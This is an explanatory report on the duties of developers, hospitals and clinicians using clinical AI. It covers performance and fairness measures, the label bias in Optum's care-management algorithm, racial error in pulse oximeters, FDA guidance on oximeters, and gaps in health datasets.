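# Duties of developers and practitioners of clinical AI: transparency, bias evaluation and inclusive data

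## Who owes what when software helps decide care

Clinical AI is software that learns from data, or generates text, and that clinicians use to diagnose and treat patients or document their care. Much of it is decision support, which gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Several parties share responsibility for each recommendation, and law, professional codes and voluntary schemes set out who explains the software, who checks it and who answers for its failures.

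One everyday type of clinical AI analyses scans and marks possible findings, such as a suspected bleed in the brain, so that the radiologist opens those scans first. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

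A risk score is a number that software computes from a patient's record, such as the chance that the patient will deteriorate overnight or return to hospital within a month. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of non-federal US acute care hospitals had predictive software of this sort in their electronic records in 2024. About half the hospitals answered the survey behind this figure, and the researchers weighted the replies to correct for those that did not.

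An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of hospitals that use Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, have adopted one. A scribe doesn't make recommendations, but it can still do harm. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic reports that its scribe changed pantoprazole, a stomach drug, to the Dutch word for plant care, and once inserted advice to continue chemotherapy after a patient had only talked about past cancer treatment.

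Each product involves a developer, a deployer, a practitioner and a patient. The developer is the company or team that builds the software and puts it on the market or into use. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or practice that uses it. The practitioner is the licensed clinician who uses the output in caring for someone, and the patient is the person whose care it affects. Only the developer has seen the training data and the design choices. The deployer knows its own patients and can test the software on them, while the practitioner sees the patient in person and can notice that the output doesn't fit.

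One organisation can hold two of these roles. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, Chang and colleagues found that 80% had models from the supplier of their electronic records and 50% had models they had built themselves. A hospital that builds its own model is both developer and deployer, so it has no outside developer to ask for documentation. In 74% of hospitals, more than one body was accountable for evaluating the models, most often a special committee or the heads of departments. We can't tell from the survey whether several bodies actually check the models or each assumes another has done so.

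### What makes a duty binding

Suppose a patient's risk score stays low while their infection worsens, the score reassures the ward staff, and the patient ends up in intensive care. Five sources of duty could apply, and they differ in whom they bind and in the consequences of ignoring them.

Statutes bind because a legislature enacted them, and regulations bind because a legislature gave an agency the power to write them. An agency can keep a product off the market, order changes or impose penalties before anyone is hurt. Its authority has limits, though, and US device law, for example, excludes some decision-support software whose basis a professional can independently review. Agencies also publish nonbinding guidance, which a developer may depart from and try to satisfy the agency in some other way.

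Negligence law applies after an injury, and the patient has to bring the claim. The patient must show that the practitioner or hospital owed a duty of care, that their conduct fell below the standard of care (what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done), and that this lapse caused the injury. The claim doesn't require a statute about AI. But until courts have decided such cases, nobody knows quite what the standard requires of a practitioner faced with a misleading score. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by how far each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. A clear liability framework came first overall, and 31% of respondents ranked it first.

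A licensing board can restrict, suspend or revoke a clinician's right to practise, whether or not a patient has sued. It cannot do this to a software company, which has no medical licence. Professional discipline therefore affects practitioners most, though they often have the least say of anyone involved over which software the hospital bought.

A developer and a hospital can agree by contract on access to test results, notice of updates, and who pays if a patient sues. A hospital with enough bargaining power can use the contract to obtain information that no statute requires the developer to disclose. An injured patient usually has no contract with the developer, so a promise of accuracy in the purchase agreement may not give the patient a claim.

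Voluntary standards are not binding by themselves. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI (HIT Consultant, 2026), but hospitals are free to ignore it. Such a standard can still have consequences if a hospital writes it into a contract, an insurer makes it a condition of cover, or an expert witness cites it in court as evidence of what careful hospitals do.

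The ethical reasons for these duties predate the software. Clinicians must avoid harming patients, and a tool that nobody has tested on patients like theirs exposes those patients to a risk that testing could have revealed. Respect for patients' choices means that people should be able to learn what shaped a decision about their own body. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), written with three clinicians and three people with type 2 diabetes, found that some patients value detailed information about their risks while others may find it overwhelming or frightening. Justice concerns how benefits and errors are distributed across groups of patients. A model can be accurate and do little harm on average while most of its errors affect the same small group.

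### Transparent to whom

"Transparency" covers three different deliveries of information, and a developer can manage one of them while failing at the others.

A regulator needs evidence of what the developer intends the software to do, how the developer tested it, and what the developer plans to change after sale. Much of this can stay confidential because the regulator judges it on everyone else's behalf.

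Deployers and practitioners need a shorter and more practical account. They need to know which patients the developer tested the model on, at what score it raises an alert, and where it fails. A model card, a short standard document describing a model's purpose, data, testing and weaknesses, is meant for them. When developers disclose little, users can only inspect the output. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that the models behind AI scribes are proprietary and vary between products, which makes independent validation difficult and leaves clinics to rely on measures of output. Checking output takes labour. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe in two months and formally rated 356 of them for wrong inclusions, omissions, inventions and bias.

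Patients need to know that software played a part in their care, what it did, and whom they can ask about it. New requirements to disclose AI use to patients came last of the seven options in the American Medical Association's survey of physicians, but that ranking measures what would make doctors trust and adopt the tools, not what patients are owed.

### How to measure a model

Anyone with a duty to test a model needs a measure of its performance. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 such measures, using a model called ADNEX as the running example. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

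A probability becomes a decision only once someone sets a threshold. At the commonly recommended 10%, ADNEX classed 578 women as high risk, and 414 of them had cancer. It classed 316 as low risk, and 20 of those had cancer too. Three measures follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Here it is 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.
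- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have the disease: 414 of 578, or 72%.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is what a practitioner wants to know when one appears. Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the software is right among patients who have the condition and among those who don't, and nobody at the bedside knows yet which group the patient is in.

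Two other measures use the predicted probabilities directly, without a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration, with 23% more women having cancer than its probabilities implied.

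AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. They add that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. Usefulness depends on how much harm the errors do, and choosing a threshold means judging that harm. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a cancer. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40% reasonable.

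### Three meanings of bias

Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, a tendency to err in one direction. ADNEX was biased in this sense because its estimates were too low across the whole range. This meaning does not involve comparing groups of patients.

In discussions of fairness, "bias" usually means unequal performance between groups. Chakradeo and colleagues cite the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, a predictor of type 2 diabetes that overestimated risk for white patients and underestimated it for Black patients. Software that writes clinical notes can also perform unequally, even though it predicts nothing. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter mistakes, and the products carried 11 and 12 of them into the note. Of the ten mistakes in rendering the patient's own words, one product reproduced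 eight and the other all ten. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest how a patient who speaks through an interpreter could end up with a less accurate record from a product that handles everyone's speech in the same way.

Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule burdens one group more than others. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, observe that unequal error rates resemble disparate impact, but that the legal standard also involves ethical, political and constitutional questions. A performance gap can be evidence of unlawful discrimination but does not settle the legal question, and a model with no measurable gap can still serve a discriminatory policy.

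### One model, two groups

Even within the second meaning, unequal performance, the verdict depends on which measure is used. For example, an alert for a serious condition might be used in two groups of 1,000 patients each. The condition affects 20% of Group A and 5% of Group B. The alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 50 |
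| Correct alerts | 160 | 40 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 10 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 950 |
| False alerts | 80 | 95 |
| All alerts | 240 | 135 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 30% |

In both groups, the model catches four in five sick patients and raises a false alarm for one in ten healthy patients, so it is fair by those measures. But an alert is correct two times out of three in Group A and fewer than one time in three in Group B, so the model is unfair by positive predictive value. If an alert leads to a biopsy or a strong drug, most of the people in Group B who receive it will not have needed it.

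Nothing in the software has gone wrong here. Group B has fewer sick people to find and more healthy people to raise false alarms about. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the relation in one line:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If prevalence differs between two groups but positive predictive value is the same, the groups must also differ in false positive rate (one minus specificity), false negative rate (one minus sensitivity), or both.

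Equalizing the predictive values in this example creates other problems. For 67% of Group B's alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 2% under the formula, giving 20 false alerts instead of 95. With the same model, a hospital can reduce false alerts by raising Group B's threshold, but this also removes correct ones. If 33 alerts remain and 22 are correct, the predictive values match, but the model misses 28 of the 50 sick patients in Group B instead of 10. The hospital also now applies a different threshold to each group, which may raise the question of disparate treatment.

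*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a risk score can meet three fairness requirements at once only if prediction is perfect or the condition is equally common in both groups. The score must be calibrated within each group, the average score of people who have the condition must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who don't. Even meeting the requirements approximately needs data close to one of those two special cases. The result applies to human judgement as well as to algorithms. The paper grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. COMPAS had unequal error rates for Black and white defendants, as its critics said, and equal calibration and predictive value, as its defenders said.

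### Why a duty has to name its measure

Comparing groups is still useful, but the arithmetic shows that neither a gap nor equal results is enough to establish whether a model is at fault. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when groups differ in disease and in exposure to its causes, the best possible model for each group will generally not perform equally across them. They advise evaluators to state their assumptions about why the groups differ and to adjust the comparison for those differences. In the example above, prevalence alone accounts for the whole gap between 67% and 30%. If sensitivity had been 80% in one group and 60% in the other, prevalence would not explain the difference, and someone would need to look for the cause. Reporting prevalence by group alongside the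 results lets readers judge whether it explains a gap.

The right measure depends on how the output is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, while calibration matters most for a score that a physician reads against a single threshold. Some researchers now openly explain their choice of measure. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* examines UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infection in children, and compares sensitivity across racial groups because a child with an infection should have the same chance of being identified whatever their race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* tracks false negatives for models that look for a disease, but false positives for a model that labels a scan "no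 finding", because a false positive there leaves disease undetected.

Paulus and Kent draw a broader distinction based on how a score is used. When it helps a patient weigh the benefits and harms of a treatment, the patient and clinician both want the most accurate estimate available, and there is little dispute about fairness between groups. When a score is used to ration something scarce, such as a transplant or a place in a care programme, patients have competing claims, and the choice of fairness measure partly determines who gets it.

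A rule requiring a hospital to "evaluate bias" specifies none of this. Chang and colleagues report that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had checked at least some of their models for bias, and 57% had checked all or most of them; another 21% did not know. A hospital that compared AUROC between groups and one that compared missed cases both count towards the 74%. In the worked example, AUROC could well be identical in the two groups because it does not depend on prevalence, so the first hospital would not learn that its alerts were right 67% of the time for some patients and 30% for others. A duty that someone could check or breach would have to specify the measure, the threshold, the groups and the size of gap that calls for action.

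Even then, the comparison is only as accurate as the records, because all these measures treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Paulus and Kent give the example of a model that directs cancer screening towards people with high cancer rates. Doctors diagnose more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities because people there get more testing, so the records show more disease there than in underserved communities, where fewer people are tested. A model trained on those diagnoses could pass a comparison between the two and still direct screening to people who already get plenty of it.

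## The care programme algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known case of a model trained on a misleading record is one trained on medical spending. Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive and scarce, so health systems use software to help choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used commercial product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

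The paper did not name the software, which is called Impact Pro. Optum, the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group, acknowledged that the software was its own (MarketBeat, 2019). By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### Sicker at the same score

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied the years 2013 to 2015. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured. The software scored each patient every year. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It sent background information to the primary care doctor of anyone above the 55th percentile and asked the doctor to consider the programme.

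Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores to the hospital's health records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. A count of conditions ignores severity, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. Based on earlier studies, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

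To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced a white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### How an accurate model produced the gap

Impact Pro used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year to predict their total medical spending in the following year. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The quantity that a model learns to predict is called its label. Impact Pro's label, spending, was a proxy for the need for care, meaning that it carried information about that need.

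The software predicted spending well for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The model would therefore have passed a calibration check against cost, the outcome it was trained to predict.

Spending on patients depends on both how ill they are and how much care they get. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore gave a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient.

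The shortfall for Black patients appears only when they are compared with equally sick white patients. On average, Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540 a year) because they were sicker, and their average score was slightly higher too. A hospital that compared only those averages might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients.

Lack of insurance can't explain the lower spending, since everyone in the sample had cover. The researchers point to difficulties with transport, work and childcare, to distrust of the health system, and to how doctors treat Black patients. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

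Leaving race out of the inputs did not change this mechanism. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such software, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) argue that a model with a biased label will be biased whatever its inputs. They add that if the label is right, including race may even help the model predict need more accurately.

### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label each time. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

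| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost makes it somewhat less accurate about spending and somewhat more accurate about illness. It also nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the group. All three labels look defensible, and a developer could pick one without noticing that the choice largely decides who gets help.

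After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted Optum, which repeated it on its own data for 3,695,943 commercially insured people. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers suggested a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

These results are easy to confuse. The 46.5% comes from a simulation that used patients' actual later health, which isn't available at enrolment. A retrained model achieved the 26.7% at one hospital. The 84% refers to excess illness in Optum's national data and can't be converted into places in a programme.

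### Who could have found the fault

The hospital could have done this analysis itself. Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with Optum until their analysis was complete. They needed the scores, the patients' health records and the knowledge that the score predicted cost. The hospital already had the scores and the records, but it is easy to overlook what a score predicts. In the playbook's worked example, a team believes its "risk engine" predicts risk, and only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts next year's spending.

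Optum could have found the problem too. Its own replication shows that it had enough data on millions of people to count their chronic conditions at each score, so outsiders only had to suggest the test.

Individual doctors had much less chance of noticing the fault, because each sees only a few patients and it shows only across thousands. Their decisions barely changed the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9%.

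The profession's usual test could not have exposed the problem either, because it measures how accurately an algorithm predicts cost. The Society of Actuaries used this test to compare ten widely used algorithms. The playbook warns that no routine check will reveal a wrong label, since someone must first specify what the model should predict.

*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* uses a scheme of duties to divide responsibility in this case among the developer, the health system and an independent auditor. Before deployment, the developer and the health system should together have asked what predicted cost measures and for whom, with the auditor overseeing them. The health system should also have used its own claims data to project how programme places would be distributed across groups relative to need. It should then have kept reporting actual enrolment, because uptake also depends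 on factors such as trust and language, which no projection captures.

So the developer has a duty to tell its customers plainly what the label is and why it thinks the label represents the outcome they care about. Someone also has to test the scores against that outcome. Both the developer and the hospital were able to do this here, but each could assume that the other had, so a contract or rule would need to make one of them responsible.

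### The reaction of Optum and New York

Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called the researchers' conclusions, and the hospital's use of the model, "misleading". Optum said the cost model was one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports that UnitedHealth also said predicting cost "is what it was designed to do".

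Nobody disputed that the model predicted cost well. The appeal to doctors' judgement is weaker, given the enrolment figures and the fact that the top 3% were identified automatically. The hospital was also using the software in an ordinary way. *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care* (Ross, 2020), an investigation for the health news site STAT, found that developers of the most widely used products advertised them as a way to direct resources to the neediest patients. None of those developers warned users about racial disparities.

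On 25 October 2019, within days of the study's publication, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Their letter called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The letter relied on a state ban on insurers using discriminatory algorithms, as Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* explains. Whether US civil rights rules apply to a tool with no race variable is a separate question.

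The letter opened an investigation, and its demand for proof put the burden on the company. New York issued narrower rules in July 2024, when the Department of Financial Services told insurers to test AI systems for unfair discrimination and held them responsible for tools they buy from others. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes a circular about underwriting and pricing, which do not include choosing patients for extra care.

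There is little evidence that the products changed. The 2019 paper describes an unpaid collaboration with Optum and a goal of putting better labels into a future version. A year later, Ross counted at least half a dozen other common products that predicted cost in a similar way, and wrote in the present tense that Optum's did too. Researchers re-analysed data from the original study in 2025 and 2026, but those data can't show what current products predict.

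### When cost is the right target

For some purposes, the user wants to predict cost. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) lists setting insurance prices, deciding how much money to hold for future claims, and risk adjustment, which matches payments to how costly an insurer's members are likely to be. A model that predicted illness and ignored spending would work badly for these purposes.

Even a health system concerned only with its budget has reason to choose patients for care programmes by avoidable cost rather than total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the use of total cost reasonable, because the programmes exist partly to save money and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings. But they also say that the programmes do not reduce spending overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and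 help at home. A cost prediction can be a sound basis for a payment but a poor basis for assigning a nurse, so each use needs its own justification.

Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, evaluated two models from their own company, a rival developer. These models also predict cost but do not use past cost as an input. Rode and Leida compared 135,247 Black people on Medicare with the same number of white people of similar ages. Among those with the top 3% of scores in one model, the Black group had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and the white group 21.7. They suggest that leaving out past cost helped.

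That may be true, but Rode and Leida's data allow another explanation. In this sample, Black people's care cost more per month ($978 against $915) with almost the same number of conditions, so the data didn't contain the spending shortfall behind the Optum result for a model to learn. Milliman also used its own software to count the conditions from claims. Illness that no doctor had recorded would be missing from both the scores and the test, a limitation that Rode and Leida partly acknowledge.

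Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that adding an input can make a model worse at predicting the true outcome, Y, when it is trained on a proxy, Y′. Let X be the existing inputs and Z the possible new one. If, among people with the same X, Z tends to rise with Y′ and fall with Y, or the reverse, then a model that is linear in Z predicts Y better when Z is left out.

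For example, two patients may have had the same medical bills last year, though one lives far from any clinic. Distance predicts lower bills next year, so adding it to the model improves the forecast of cost. But the patient who lives far away probably had to be sicker to have the same bills, and the improved forecast ranks that patient lower.

### Auditing a label

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* sets out a procedure based on the lesson of the 2019 study. An organisation lists its algorithms, screens each one, retrains or suspends those that fail, and makes a named person responsible for the list. To begin screening, it writes down what the algorithm should ideally predict beside what it actually predicts. For instance, a clinic may want to predict which patients will choose to miss an appointment, but have a model trained on all missed appointments, including those of people who had no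 way to get there.

The auditor then ranks patients by score and plots the ideal target separately for each group. If the lines diverge, the same score means different levels of need in different groups. At one medical centre, emergency doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss. The playbook uses this list to test the centre's triage index, which depends partly on the resources a patient is likely to consume. The index caught those conditions more often in white patients than in Black patients.

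Such a test depends on how well it measures need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating software before deployment, sets three requirements for the measure: it must be independent of the training label, a clinician must be able to defend it as tracking need rather than use of services, and it must come from outside the model's input data. If no measure meets these requirements, the framework treats the audit as informative only. Milliman's count of medical conditions from claims would probably not meet the third.

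*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) uses a newer method, which looks for the problem by measuring how well a model can learn from each group's data under a given label. Among high-risk patients, this measure differed clearly between Black and white patients when the label was total cost, but not detectably when the label was chronic conditions.

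Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used a synthetic dataset that the 2019 team had released and converted the commercial score into a predicted number of conditions. The average prediction was almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions against 1.36 observed. But predictions were on average 0.78 conditions too low for a group with hypertension and many earlier conditions, about a third of the records, and too high for healthier groups. The underestimated group contained 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients'. Within it, the score also underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than white patients'. Part of the racial gap therefore came from underestimating illness in very sick patients of either race, and part from underestimating it more in Black patients than in similar white patients.

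Training a model on chronic conditions removed any detectable racial gap within the groups and left a small one overall. A model trained on cost also overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, which an audit of race alone would have missed. The data are synthetic, so the sizes of these gaps may not hold for real patients.

Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. The playbook describes an organisation that wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. It trained its model only on patients who had had a blood sugar test, because a model trained on all patients would have treated the untested ones as if their results were normal. It then applied the model to everyone and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest predicted risk. In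 early results, these were disproportionately patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods.

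## Health datasets that leave groups out, and the STANDING Together recommendations

A missing test leaves a visible gap in a patient's record, which a clinic can fill by sending a testing kit. If a test is inaccurate for some patients, however, their records still look complete, and a model trained on those records learns the error. Pulse oximeters have introduced such errors into hospital records. These finger clips estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and they often read too high on darker skin because of the way melanin absorbs light (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, *Research Highlights How Racial Bias in Pulse Oximeters Affects Black Patients*, 2026).

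### Missed low oxygen and misread skin

In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with the oxygen level in arterial blood, measured within ten minutes of each other. When the oximeter read 92% to 96% at the University of Michigan Hospital, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. These patients were ill enough to need an arterial blood test, so the figures don't show how common dangerously low oxygen is among all Black patients in hospital.

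*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found a similar disparity on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* criticizes nearly all the recent hospital studies for pooling devices from several manufacturers. This is a good reason not to blame any particular oximeter, but it doesn't help the patients, who were measured with whichever device the hospital owned.

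The effect on health is less certain. In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, which covers 87,971 patients, higher rates of hidden low oxygen were associated with more deaths and organ dysfunction. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of many such studies, found insufficient evidence to conclude firmly whether the disparity leads to worse outcomes for Black patients.

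The error can also affect diagnoses. Sleep clinics often use oximeters to grade sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens at night. Oxygen-based scoring detected roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). A model trained to predict those severity scores would reproduce the undercount.

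Software that classifies skin images has performed worse on dark skin. In 2022 Daneshjou and colleagues published a test set called Diverse Dermatology Images. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) describes it as 656 images of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result, in three groups from light to dark skin. An early report on the project, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), found that existing classifiers did worse on these images than on their original tests, and that dark skin and uncommon diseases both contributed. One classifier had been trained on images from the same sites, so unfamiliar clinics probably don't explain its decline. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled later studies and found that AUROC was 0.07 lower on darker skin.

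Missing diseases may reduce the accuracy of skin-image models more than skin tone does. Public image collections consist mostly of light skin and suspected cancers, while many patients in ordinary clinics have eczema or infections. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effects of disease and skin tone. Balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across categories, fell from 0.62 to 0.21 when a model trained on cancer images was tested on unfamiliar conditions. When the diagnoses were broadly matched, the gap between skin tones was only 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and accuracy was not always lowest for the darkest group. The test had just 55 to 77 images per skin-tone group, too few to establish how much tone matters, but a collection can fail patients by leaving out their diseases as well as their skin tones.

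### The FDA's unfinished oximeter guidance

In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin, MedTech Dive reports. This modest advice had limited effect. Only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contain any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance, according to Sleep Review. Some manufacturers might have tested on dark skin without mentioning it, but hospitals couldn't tell from the summaries.

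According to FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*, the agency warned patients and clinicians about the problem in 2021, consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024, and issued new draft guidance on 7 January 2025. The draft raises the minimum to 150 participants in three skin-tone groups, with at least a quarter in each. Testers would grade skin by eye on the ten-shade Monk scale and also measure it objectively. According to Undark (2025), manufacturers could submit new performance data for oximeters already on sale, which the FDA intends to review within 30 days, and the agency proposes to publish a list of the devices it has reviewed.

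The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists finishing it among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, which the agency will publish if resources permit. The FDA aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the close of comments, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. For this draft, that period ends in about March 2028, so the agency is not late by its own standard. But critics of the draft point out in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* that researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago.

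Some manufacturers have acted ahead of the guidance. Philips won clearance in July 2026 for a sensor it describes as accurate across skin tones (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*), and Medtronic makes a similar claim for a new system. Neither product corrects readings already in hospital databases.

### How groups drop out of the data

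*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways datasets become unrepresentative. Some start with enrolment. People with limited mobility may be unable to attend a trial's screening appointment, and a questionnaire in one language excludes people who don't read that language. Most health datasets come from a few countries.

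Routine care data can be collected without enrolling people in a study, but they cover only people who reached care. Patients who can't afford the journey have fewer appointments, so their records contain less information. A dataset from large city hospitals may include hardly anyone from remote areas.

The way data are recorded can also hide or exclude groups. Staff may guess a patient's ethnicity instead of asking, or enter "unknown". Curators, who assemble datasets, may merge small groups into "other" or delete patients who don't fit the available categories, such as those whose gender is recorded as neither male nor female. Often there is no field for this information at all. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites a finding that only 2.1% of skin images had a skin-type label. Without labels, nobody can tell which skin types are underrepresented.

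Perfect records would not remove every bias. The spending data behind Optum's algorithm were accurate, and they accurately recorded unequal care.

### The margin of error for a small group

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 900 white patients and 36 Black patients who became seriously ill. The model flagged 720 of the white patients (80%) and 25 of the Black patients (69%). The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is

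margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed share and n the number of patients. For white patients the margin is 2.6 percentage points, so the true sensitivity probably lies between 77% and 83%. For Black patients it is 15 points, giving a range of 54% to 84%. The model may work equally well for both groups, or it may miss nearly half of the sick Black patients. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

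The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so cutting it to a third takes nine times as many. The hospital would need about 325 seriously ill Black patients to bring the margin down to 5 points. Patients who stayed well don't count, because sensitivity is measured only among those who became ill.

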